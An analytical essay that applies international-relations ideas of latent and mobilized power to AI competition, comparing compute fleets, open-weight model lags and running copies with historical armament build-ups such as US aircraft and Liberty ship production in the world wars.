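# Latent and mobilized AI power: how fast followers could scale up

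## Latent and mobilized power in international relations

In the study of international relations, latent power is the wealth, people and know-how from which a state could build armed force, and mobilized power is the force it already has and can use. The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where a company or government may have a model as good as the leader's but few chips to run it on. It is far from clear that such a rival restrains the leader at all. That depends largely on how fast the rival could turn what it has into working capability, a problem that scholars of war and rearmament have long studied.

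### Wealth and armies

The standard modern account comes from John Mearsheimer, a realist political scientist. Realists explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (Mearsheimer 2001) defines latent power as the socio-economic ingredients of military power, above all a state's wealth and the size of its population. Mearsheimer calls mobilized power "military power" and defines it as a state's army and the air and naval forces that support it. He puts armies first because he thinks great powers win their wars mainly on the ground.

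Latent and mobilized power are both stocks of assets that an observer can count before a war begins. Mearsheimer rejects the rival definition of power, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, because under it nobody can measure power until the contest is over. That definition also implies that Russia was stronger than France in 1812, which Mearsheimer thinks is plainly false. Napoleon invaded that June with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000, but the Russians destroyed his army within six months. Mearsheimer accepts that a count of assets predicts victory only loosely, since strategy, resolve, weather and disease also affect the outcome.

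He measures latent power by wealth alone, reasoning that great wealth requires a large population but a large population does not guarantee wealth. He looks for "mobilizable wealth", the part a state can spend on defense, and for command of the newest industries. For 1816 to 1960, his index gives equal weight to iron and steel production and to energy consumption. From 1960 he uses gross national product (GNP), partly because steel was becoming less central to the leading economies. GNP would have been misleading for the earlier period because Britain and Russia had similar GNPs for most of the nineteenth century, but Russian peasants consumed much of what they grew, which left little to pay for guns. To assess military power, he looks at the size and strength of armies and whether they can reach an opponent. When he compares Germany with the Soviet Union, he treats the number of divisions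 as the key indicator.

On this account, wealth and force diverge because states convert different shares of their wealth into force, do so with different efficiency, and buy different kinds of force. Between 1820 and 1890, for example, Britain always held at least 45 percent of the wealth of the European great powers, and close to 70 percent in the middle decades of the century. Yet it spent a smaller share of that wealth on defense than any of its rivals, put much of the money into its navy, and never provoked a coalition against itself. It did not raise a large army because one would have been of little use across the English Channel. Fear for the economy can also limit military spending. In the 1930s, British ministers restrained rearmament because they thought a sudden increase would wreck the finances that any long war would depend on.

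### Germany and the Soviet Union, 1940–45

Mearsheimer's most striking pair concerns efficiency. The table gives his figures.

| | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Share of European wealth, 1940 | about 36% | about 28% |
| Share of national income spent on defense, 1942 | 63% | 61% |
| Tanks produced, 1942 | 9,200 | 24,446 |
| Tanks produced, 1941–45 | 41,500 | 92,600 |
| Aircraft produced, 1941–45 | 76,200 | 102,600 |
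| Divisions, June 1941 | 199 | 211 |
| Divisions, January 1945 | 276 | 473 |

The wealth shares for 1940 understate the German advantage at its height. By late 1941 the Soviet Union had lost territory holding 71 percent of its iron ore, 63 percent of its coal and 58 percent of its capacity to make crude steel, and by 1942 Germany appears to have had more than three times as much wealth. Yet Soviet factories built 2.7 times as many tanks as German ones that year, or roughly eight times as many per unit of wealth. This ratio somewhat overstates how much better the Soviet Union was at turning wealth into weapons, because Germany also needed other weapons to fight Britain and the United States. Mearsheimer's artillery figures for 1942, 127,000 Soviet pieces against 12,000 German, are so lopsided that the two countries probably counted different things. The tank and aircraft totals are more reliable,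 and they also show the Soviet Union producing more than Germany.

Mearsheimer argues that the Soviet Union outproduced Germany in weapons because its economy, like the American one, was far better organized to mass-produce them. The more obvious explanations do not account for the gap. Germany devoted a slightly larger share of its national income to the war, Allied bombing had barely touched German production at this stage, and American aid under Lend-Lease amounted to only a small percentage of Soviet output.

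The Soviet mobilization looks very fast when measured from the invasion, but much slower when one includes the decade that made it possible. The organization that performed so well in 1942 was the product of the brutal industrialization that Stalin had carried through in the 1930s. A generation earlier, Russia had fought Germany without that industrial base. It made 28,000 machine guns between 1914 and 1917, compared with Germany's 280,000, and in 1915 some of its soldiers had to wait for others to fall before they had a rifle.

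### What governs conversion

Half a century before Mearsheimer's book, Klaus Knorr's *The War Potential of Nations* (1956) divided latent strength into three elements: economic capacity, the will to fight and the administrative skill of government. In a later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, Knorr distinguished military capabilities ready for immediate use from a nation's ability to produce more. He argued that the value of potential depends largely on how fast a state can mobilize it.

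The speed of economic mobilization depends partly on how closely existing resources resemble what the armed forces need. A labor force with many trained reservists is closer to being an army than one without them, and a truck factory is closer to making tanks than a furniture factory is. Speed also depends on how easily workers and factories can switch tasks. Knorr thought they could do so more easily in advanced and fast-growing economies. He reports the economist Arthur Pigou's estimate that by 1900 industrial nations could divert about half their productive capacity to war. But the shift took time, as Germany's output of combat munitions in 1939 was only a fifth of its 1944 level.

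Administrative competence covers how efficiently ministries, firms and armed services turn inputs into usable force, and how quickly they make and carry out decisions. Knorr remarked that because major weapons take years to develop and produce, a one-year lag can alter the military balance. He conceded that competence and will are both hard to measure, though others have tried. In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler (1980) argued that forecasting who wins a war requires a measure of political capacity, meaning how well a political system can mobilize its resources, as well as a measure of the resources themselves.

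Fareed Zakaria and Thomas Christensen developed this political side further. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose 1998) groups them with several other scholars who accept that relative material power drives foreign policy in the long run but argue that it works through governments and is subject to their constraints. In Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power*, "what matters is state power, not national power", where state power is the portion of the nation's resources that the government can extract for its own purposes. His case is the United States, which became perhaps the richest country in the world after the Civil War. Presidents and secretaries of state repeatedly tried to turn that wealth into influence abroad, but their tiny central bureaucracy could not extract men or money from the states or from society at large. American policy caught up with the country's wealth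 only when a modern administrative state emerged in the 1880s and 1890s.

Mearsheimer argues instead that the United States kept a small army in those decades because a small army was enough to dominate the Western Hemisphere. The disagreement matters for estimating how fast a rich but lightly armed state could arm. In Mearsheimer's account, the country chose not to arm and could have done so once it had a reason, whereas in Zakaria's it first had to build a government capable of arming it, which took decades. Rosecrance (2002) notes in a footnote to *War and Peace*, a critical review of Mearsheimer's book, that the American army had briefly been larger than its counterparts in continental Europe, and connects that army with the Civil War and the conflicts with Mexico. This complicates Zakaria's account, because a weak central state could evidently raise a huge force in an emergency. How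 much a government can extract seems to depend on how frightened its citizens are as well as on how many officials it employs.

Christensen's *Useful Adversaries* examines the same difficulty in peacetime. He uses "national political power" to mean leaders' ability to mobilize people and materials behind a security policy. By Rose's account, Christensen finds that Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958 each saw a shift in the international balance that called for a long and expensive effort, but doubted that the public would accept the sacrifice. Both governments manipulated or prolonged hostility with the other to win domestic support for the larger program. This secured the mobilization but resulted in a conflict that neither needed.

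Population and gross domestic product (GDP) are gross figures, and Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that they mislead because they leave out a country's liabilities. He proposes subtracting liabilities from assets, which reveals weaknesses in countries such as China that the gross totals hide. Mearsheimer's peasants illustrate the same problem, since the grain they eat cannot feed soldiers. A resource already committed to one use is latent power only to the extent that someone can redirect it.

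### Balancing, buck-passing and delay

A state's latent power restrains a stronger rival only if the state decides to use it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz distinguished two ways to do this: internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, and external balancing, in which it joins with others. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, points out that an alliance can be a cost-effective substitute for building up one's own forces. It can also be quicker, because an ally's forces already exist, though they help only if the ally sends them.

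A threatened state can do even less by holding back and leaving another state to resist the aggressor, which realists call buck-passing. According to Snyder, Mearsheimer finds in his historical cases that threatened great powers usually prefer it to balancing. The buck-passer avoids the fighting, and the other two states may exhaust each other and leave it stronger than both. A state with several enemies can also use buck-passing to deal with them one at a time. But if the other state fails to resist, or resists and loses, the buck-passer faces a strengthened aggressor alone.

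The choice between balancing and buck-passing depends partly on the number of great powers and their relative strength. With only two, there is nobody to pass the buck to. With several of roughly equal strength, buck-passing is tempting because any one of them might hold off an attacker alone. When one state is much stronger than the rest, each of the others is too weak to hold it off alone and all have a strong common interest in joining forces, yet Mearsheimer finds buck-passing even then. States that share a land border with the aggressor balance sooner than those separated from it by water.

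Europe in the 1930s is the standard case of balancing that came late. France and Britain each tried to leave the task of containing Germany to the other, as did the Soviet Union and the Western powers. Some of this buck-passing was reasonable at the time, because a single opponent could still hope to contain Germany. Britain gave up the policy in March 1939, when Germany absorbed what was left of Czechoslovakia. Stalin persisted until France fell in 1940 and then found himself alone on the continent with Germany. In Randall Schweller's interpretation, which Rose quotes, Stalin had counted France and Britain as a third force able to fight Germany to a standstill, and had planned for a Europe in which everyone else was exhausted.

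Misjudgments of that kind explain much of the rest. In a study of Britain around 1900, which Rose also discusses, Aaron Friedberg found that officials did not steadily adjust their estimates of the country's relative decline as the facts changed. Departments made separate assessments and relied on simple numbers that were familiar but ill-suited to the task. Zakaria and Christensen both observe that leaders often notice a gradual trend only when a shock makes it visible. Latent power is particularly easy to misjudge because it is less visible than an army. RAND analysts cautioned in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (2000) that visible military indicators give an incomplete and perhaps misleading picture of what a country can do.

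### If potential always arrived in time

The distinction between latent and mobilized power would matter little if states could always turn latent power into force before they urgently needed it. One could then rank states by wealth and ignore their armies. The best example for this view comes from Rosecrance, who writes that American latent power could "quickly be translated" into actual strength. It was soon enough to fight Germany and Japan together, and mobilization went so well that by 1943 American planners were already moving toward a return to civilian production.

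The United States had unusual advantages, with an ocean on either side and allies who were already fighting. The Soviet Union had no ocean to protect it, but it had enough territory to lose roughly 40 percent of its national income between 1940 and 1942 and keep producing. Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had neither an ocean to protect them nor enough territory to absorb such losses. Germany conquered them in the spring of 1940, along with France, and immediately began using their economies for itself, including resources that might have armed its opponents. Knorr observes that before nuclear weapons existed, many states were overrun before they could mobilize. He adds that a large nuclear war would leave no time to mobilize, so only forces that were already prepared could deter an attack.

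The United States could mobilize far more power than Japan, but this potential did not deter Japan from attacking in 1941. In Rosecrance's reading, Japanese planners assumed that the war would be short and that a few early victories would bring the Americans to a compromise. American potential won the war, but latent power does not deter an opponent who expects the fighting to end before that power is mobilized.

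Even with enough time, a state may not convert its wealth into military power. Japan's GNP had overtaken the Soviet Union's by 1987, yet Japan kept a small military and relied on the United States for its security. Mearsheimer draws a similar lesson from the early Cold War, when Britain, France, West Germany and Italy allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, although the United States was much richer. If wealth were power, he says, they should have done the opposite. This inference is weaker than he suggests because it assumes that states balance against whoever is strongest, whereas Rosecrance cites Stephen Walt's argument that power and threat are different. Western Europeans may have trusted Washington more than Moscow. Better evidence for distinguishing wealth from power is that wealth was a tolerable guide to the outcome of long wars of attrition but a poor guide to contests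 that ended in weeks.

### The terms applied to AI

For AI, latent power means the resources from which a developer or state could build usable capability. These include know-how, money, staff and chips now doing other work, and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever holds them run the model. Mobilized power means capability that is already running, with the people to operate it and the connections to users and machines that it needs to have an effect. Training a model and running it (inference) both use compute, the processing capacity of AI chips. The leader is the developer, state or bloc with the most capable deployed AI, and a follower is any rival behind it. A rival with weights as good as the leader's may therefore still be a follower, because it cannot deploy them on the same scale.

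| | Among states | Among AI developers and their governments |
|---|---|---|
| Latent power | Wealth, population, advanced industry | Weights, know-how, money, staff, chips on other work |
| Mobilized power | Armies with air and naval support | Models running at scale, with staff and working deployments |
| Internal balancing | Rearming | Buying chips, building data centers, hiring |
| External balancing | Forming alliances | Pooling or leasing compute, sharing models |
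| Buck-passing | Leaving another state to resist | Leaving another developer or government to pay for a counterweight |

The conditions on conversion also carry over to AI. Knorr's point about resources that already resemble what the armed forces need applies directly to chips. A firm that rents out AI chips by the hour can in principle load a different model onto them, while a firm with the same value in cash must first find chips, a building and electricity. Beckley's subtraction applies as well. If a company has promised nine-tenths of its fleet to paying customers, it can redirect only the remaining tenth unless it breaks contracts or someone compels it to. Zakaria's distinction separates the chips on a country's soil from those its government can command. A state that hosts several large developers may have many chips on its soil but command few of them.

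The analogy is weakest when it comes to copying, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them almost for free, whereas nobody can copy an armored division. Know-how in this form can spread much faster than the chips and staff needed to exploit it, so the gap between latent and mobilized power may well be wider in AI than it ever was in armaments.

Mobilization time is the time from a decision to scale up until the added capability is in use. Ordering chips or finishing a building that still lacks power does not end it. It excludes the months or years before the decision, while rivals misread the trend or wait for each other to act. The total delay in a response includes both periods. Britain's delay in the 1930s came largely before it decided to scale up.

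A multipolar check is restraint on one AI power by others that can defend against it, deter it or outbid it. These three methods depend on latent power to different degrees. Defense requires systems that are already running when an attack comes. A rival trying to outbid the leader for customers or allies can offer some capacity it has not yet built, if those customers or allies are willing to wait. Deterrence can rest on latent power alone if the leader believes that followers would mobilize it before the leader's own AI-accelerated progress put the leader out of their reach.

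## What matching model weights do and do not give

Several developers publish the weights of their models, so any company or state with the hardware can run these open-weight models. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, a holder of the weights can keep its data private, adapt the model to its own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. It can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies.

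Thieves would gain the same freedom, but it might not help them much. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, China steals finished American weights but never closes the gap. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes this to compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar argument about the present, predicting that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025 but that the United States would keep its advantage in the number and quality of its chips. The forecast about models was slightly too bold, since the best Chinese models still trailed by some months in 2026.

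### From weights to a working service

A large model needs many chips working as one machine. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates that a cluster of 384 linked Ascends is about the right unit for serving it. Serving software spreads the model across the chips, groups requests from many users and keeps track of each conversation. It also has to suit the hardware. For example, Huawei's older 910C chips cannot work directly with the 8-bit number format DeepSeek uses to train its models, so DeepSeek converts the weights to another format before running them on those chips.

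Even a well-adapted fleet of chips produces less than its specifications allow. In Cunningham's model, 16,000 Ascend chips running V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, could in theory process 6.9 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). He puts realistic output at 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, or 30 to 55 percent less, because machines fail and demand is uneven.

Good engineers can recover some of that loss, and Chinese start-ups are hiring them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, examined 1,604 Chinese AI job postings. Moonshot wanted someone to buy cloud computing, MiniMax sought engineers to help build and run its own data centers, and DeepSeek advertised a data-center post in Inner Mongolia.

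Whoever holds the weights also needs customers, who pay for the chips and give the model work to do. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese firms' models may be only months behind, but the firms cannot buy a comparable fleet of chips with that income.

Lack of money also makes it harder to train a successor, and without one the copied model soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Someone who obtains the weights benefits from all that spending but still needs money for the research and training behind the next model.

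Cunningham estimates that repeating the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 could take about 49 days on a cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, with a plausible range of 33 to 146 days. At the same efficiency, 16,000 chips would need about five months. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing the whole program requires.

### How far followers trail

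The broadest measure of the gap between open and closed models is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was about three months.

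Individual scores are less precise than the average suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so comparing any two models cannot establish the lag to within a month.

A four-month lag means that a closed model first reached the follower's present score four months ago. The follower may need longer than that to reach the leader's present score. Eight ECI points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. yaroslavvb (2026) draws the same distinction in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on that index, matching a closed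 model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by then.

AISI measured a narrower skill, the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging from exercises for technically trained novices to problems for specialists. It also had the models attack simulated networks, including one called "The Last Ones". Attacking that network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

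On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline range for the lag, 4 to 7 months, comes from these comparisons and is down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other Chinese model tested, was five months behind on the separate tasks. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was released. V4-Pro's lag in sustained attacks was therefore longer than the headline range implies.

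AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its results on separate tasks, because they come from fewer tests. The networks also had no active defenders, unlike well-defended real ones. AISI also warns that its findings do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Later tests suggest they had not done so by the summer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model for cyber work, 6 to 7 months behind.

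| Reading | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

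Followers thus seem to be about four months behind in general and more like half a year behind in some of the skills that matter for security. All these lags are measured between public releases, so a leader that uses a better model internally before releasing it is further ahead than they indicate.

### The fleets behind the models

Differences in compute are much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) tentatively estimated that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) refined these figures and added two more companies. The figures cover the compute each developer uses, whoever owns it.

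| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate is based on the company's disclosure that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). An H100 with its share of supporting equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s supplies roughly three-quarters more compute than a megawatt of H100s. As a check, Epoch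 also calculated from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the result from power.

Anthropic's figure is less secure because it depends on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a rival, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch assumes that slightly over half of this powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that the rest powered Nvidia and Google chips, at about 977 per megawatt. This gives roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents from Trainium2 and 650,000 from the other chips, or 1.19 million in total. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet unless much of the growth came late in the year or its chips were cheaper. For xAI, Epoch could start from the company's two large data centers in Memphis, which held about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

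Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so figures for their foreign competitors come from weaker sources. The best figure for a leading Chinese developer is for DeepSeek, and it comes from a leak. In July 2026 a purported transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulated online (The Low Down). According to minutes cited in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe the remarks only as "widely attributed" to Liang, but also report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread.

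If the figure is right, OpenAI had 87 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as DeepSeek had by mid-2026. OpenAI also had more than half as much as all of China, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek has little compute even compared with other Chinese companies that have AI chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, yet Cunningham ranks the model below the leading ones. The number of chips a company has and the quality of its models therefore don't always match.

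The French developer Mistral has 18,000 GB200 "systems" in operation, according to their supplier, Nvidia. If each system is a single processor, they amount to about 45,500 H100-equivalents. The law firm Linklaters describes financing for another 13,800 newer GB300s near Paris, which are due to start operating in the second quarter of 2026 and would bring the total to around 80,000 H100-equivalents.

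H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which matters more for training than for inference. The speed of generating text often depends on how fast a chip can move data through its memory, where Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. Cunningham finds that replacing one Nvidia GB300 takes about four Huawei Ascends for inference and eight to ten for training. A follower with Huawei chips can therefore run copies of today's model more easily than it can train the next one.

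### Counting running copies

A simple formula turns a fleet into a number of copies that can work at the same time:

running copies = chips × share used for inference × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Suppose half the chips do inference, which is roughly how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. If each of those chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 50, one chip supports 20 copies. A leader with 1.7 million H100-equivalents could then run 17 million copies, and a follower with 100,000 could run 1 million. Mistral's 45,500 could run 455,000 copies, and DeepSeek's 20,000 could run 200,000.

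The figures of 1,000 and 50 are illustrative. Cunningham cites a test in which a rack of 72 GB300s handled about 79 billion tokens a day, or about 12,700 a second per chip. This is far more than 1,000 partly because a GB300 does the work of several H100s. The count may also include text that the model reads, which takes less work than text it writes. A higher figure would not change the ratio between the two fleets. If each chip handled five times as many tokens, both sides would have five times as many copies, and the leader would still have 17 times as many as the follower.

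The ratio also depends on how each side uses its chips. A follower that put every chip on inference would have 2 million copies and cut the leader's advantage to 8.5 to 1, but it would have to halt work on its next model. The leader can't devote all 17 million copies to a contest with a rival either. OpenAI's inference chips already serve about a billion users, and Epoch's work on inference capacity suggests that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

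The model also affects the ratio. According to the minutes that Yicai Global reports, the largest models use roughly 800 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, while China's most advanced use tens of billions. If so, a follower running its own model could get many more copies from each chip than the leader does. A follower that stole the leader's weights would lose this advantage, because it would have to run a model that needs more computation per token on its own small fleet of chips.

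### Why 17 times the copies is not 17 times the power

Some work has to happen in sequence. If a share *s* of a project is sequential, Amdahl's law says that *N* copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*). When a tenth of the work is sequential, a million copies and 17 million copies are both almost exactly ten times as fast as one. Even if only a millionth of the work is sequential, 17 million copies are less than twice as fast as a million.

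But the rule applies to a single project, and a leader with 17 million copies would run many at once. Work such as answering customers or searching thousands of programs for security flaws can be divided almost perfectly among copies, so the leader could do 17 times as much of it. The follower may not need that much. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A follower that wants to threaten a few important targets, or to check its own software for flaws, needs only enough copies for that job, however many the leader has. If it wants to compete with the leader for customers, it faces the full 17-fold disadvantage.

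Research falls in between. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and miss the same things, so additional copies will increasingly duplicate each other's work. Economists often represent this by assuming research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.7, 17 times as many researchers produce about 7 times as much, and with 0.5 they produce about 4 times as much. These exponents are only illustrations, because nobody has established the right one for AI copies.

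Copies doing AI research also need chips for their experiments, and those chips cannot run more copies at the same time. A leader with 17 times the fleet has 17 times as many chips for experiments too, so it keeps an advantage in research, though diminishing returns reduce it.

The follower can save effort by learning from the leader. Epoch AI points out that most research compute goes on finding out what works, so a competitor who already knows could reproduce the results with a fraction of the compute. This helps a follower stay close behind, but it is less useful for overtaking, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it catches up.

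A shortage of chips also gives followers a strong reason to use each one efficiently. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 Ascends could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, 3.5 times as many as with V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek, an update at the end of July made Flash substantially better than April's preview of Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks, without changing Flash's size or design. If those results carry over to ordinary work, then in about three months DeepSeek more than tripled the number of copies it could run on the same chips at roughly the ability of April's Pro.

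AISI's tests show a smaller saving where abilities were closer to equal. A long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. These are list prices, which include any profit each company takes, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each run used. The leader can also study any efficient design that a follower publishes with its weights and run it on a much larger fleet, while the follower cannot inspect the leader's closed models.

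## Munitions in two world wars and for Ukraine

A follower that is short of chips has to build or buy more, and the best-documented build-ups of this kind are of armaments. The United States has tried three times to use its very large economy to produce weapons quickly, in 1917, from 1938, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Union made a similar attempt after the 2022 invasion. Rosecrance's claim that American latent power could quickly become actual strength fits 1942 well but fits 1917 and the years since 2022 badly.

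### Too late for 1918

The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, 19 months before the Armistice. American mills made more than twice as much steel as German ones, so the country already had far more latent power by Mearsheimer's usual measure. It sent about two million soldiers to France in those 19 months, but most of their heavy weapons came from its allies. Leonard Ayres, who ran the War Department's statistics branch, published the official figures in *The War with Germany* (1919). The army had about 3,500 artillery pieces in France, fewer than 500 of them American-made. It used roughly 2,250 at the front, of which little more than 100 were American-made.

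The US Army entered the war with 55 airplanes, all trainers and nearly all obsolete. In May 1917 the French premier, Alexandre Ribot, asked for 4,500 American aircraft at the front the following year, and in July Congress voted $640 million for aviation. No American firm had a combat aircraft worth building, so a technical mission spent the summer in Europe choosing designs, mainly the DH-4, a British two-seater. American engineers had to redraw its plans for their own production methods and fit a new engine, the Liberty. American-built DH-4s began flying over the front in August 1918, 16 months after the declaration of war. By Ayres's count, 667 of the 2,698 aircraft sent forward for American airmen were American-made, and France supplied most of the rest.

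Artillery production ran into trouble with the recoil mechanism of the French 75-millimeter field gun, which the army had decided to copy. The mechanism was a sealed cylinder of oil and compressed air. French workshops finished these cylinders to very fine tolerances, and American firms had never made one. Shipbuilding was late too. Construction of Hog Island, a giant new shipyard near Philadelphia, began in September 1917, and the yard delivered its first cargo ship three weeks after the Armistice.

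Rifles and explosives arrived in time, and in both cases foreign customers had paid for the factories. Britain had ordered rifles from three large American plants early in the war. As those contracts ran out in 1917, the plants switched to a version of the same rifle that took American cartridges, and made more than two million before the Armistice. Allied orders had also built up the explosives industry, above all DuPont. According to Ayres, America produced roughly as much smokeless powder during the 19 months as Britain and France combined.

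The artillery figures understate the American effort. France had spare gun-making capacity and needed steel and other raw materials, so buying French guns also saved scarce shipping space. Much American production was meant for a 1919 campaign that never took place. But an army without such allies would have had almost no artillery for its first year and a half of war.

### Aircraft before and after Pearl Harbor

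The Americans had more warning before the Second World War. The table gives official figures for military aircraft built in the United States, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Year | Military aircraft |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,800 |
| 1939 | 2,200 |
| 1940 | 6,000 |
| 1941 | 19,400 |
| 1942 | 47,800 |
| 1943 | 85,900 |
| 1944 | 96,300 |

American aircraft output grew almost elevenfold between 1938 and 1941, although the country was at war for only the last three weeks of that period. The industry was no longer small by then, and from 1941 to 1944 its output grew another fivefold. This later growth was far larger in absolute terms, and larger still by weight, because heavy bombers made up more of the total.

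Britain and France started the expansion. In 1938 France ordered 100 Curtiss fighters, and Britain ordered 200 Lockheed patrol bombers and 200 trainers from North American Aviation. Congress lifted an arms embargo in November 1939 on condition that buyers paid cash, and much larger orders followed. France paid for a new wing at Pratt & Whitney's engine works in Connecticut, and Britain later paid for another. When France fell in June 1940, Britain took over the French contracts, so the factories kept working.

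By then the American government was ordering too. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 airplanes a year. In August his administration set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which financed factories and leased them to private firms. The Army's large assembly plants at Fort Worth, Tulsa, Omaha and Kansas City all date from before Pearl Harbor. In the second half of 1942, production passed the rate Roosevelt had asked for. That was a little over two years after his speech, although counting from Pearl Harbor gives less than a year.

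The Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan took longer. Ford engineers visited the Consolidated company in San Diego in January 1941, saw workers building B-24 bombers largely by hand, and proposed to build one an hour on an assembly line. Ford broke ground in April 1941. The plant completed its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and finished only a few dozen that year. It reached its intended rate of more than 400 a month in 1944, about three years after groundbreaking.

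Part of the delay came from Ford's car-making method of stamping parts with hard steel dies, which are expensive and slow to make but pay off over a long run of identical products. The Army kept changing the B-24 in response to combat reports, and many changes required new tooling. The plant also stood in farmland some 30 miles from Detroit, with too little housing nearby for a workforce that peaked at about 42,000. Workers left almost as fast as Ford could train them. By the end of the war, Willow Run had produced more than 8,000 B-24s, including kits for other plants to assemble. The slow start made a very high production rate possible later, but this was useful only because the war lasted long enough.

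### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, also began with a British order. In December 1940 Britain contracted for 60 freighters from two new yards, in Richmond, California, and Portland, Maine. The Richmond yard did not exist when Britain signed, but it launched its first ship in August 1941 and completed it in October, ten months after the contract. The American government adapted the design for its own program, and yards delivered more than 500 Liberty ships in 1942 and more than 1,200 in 1943.

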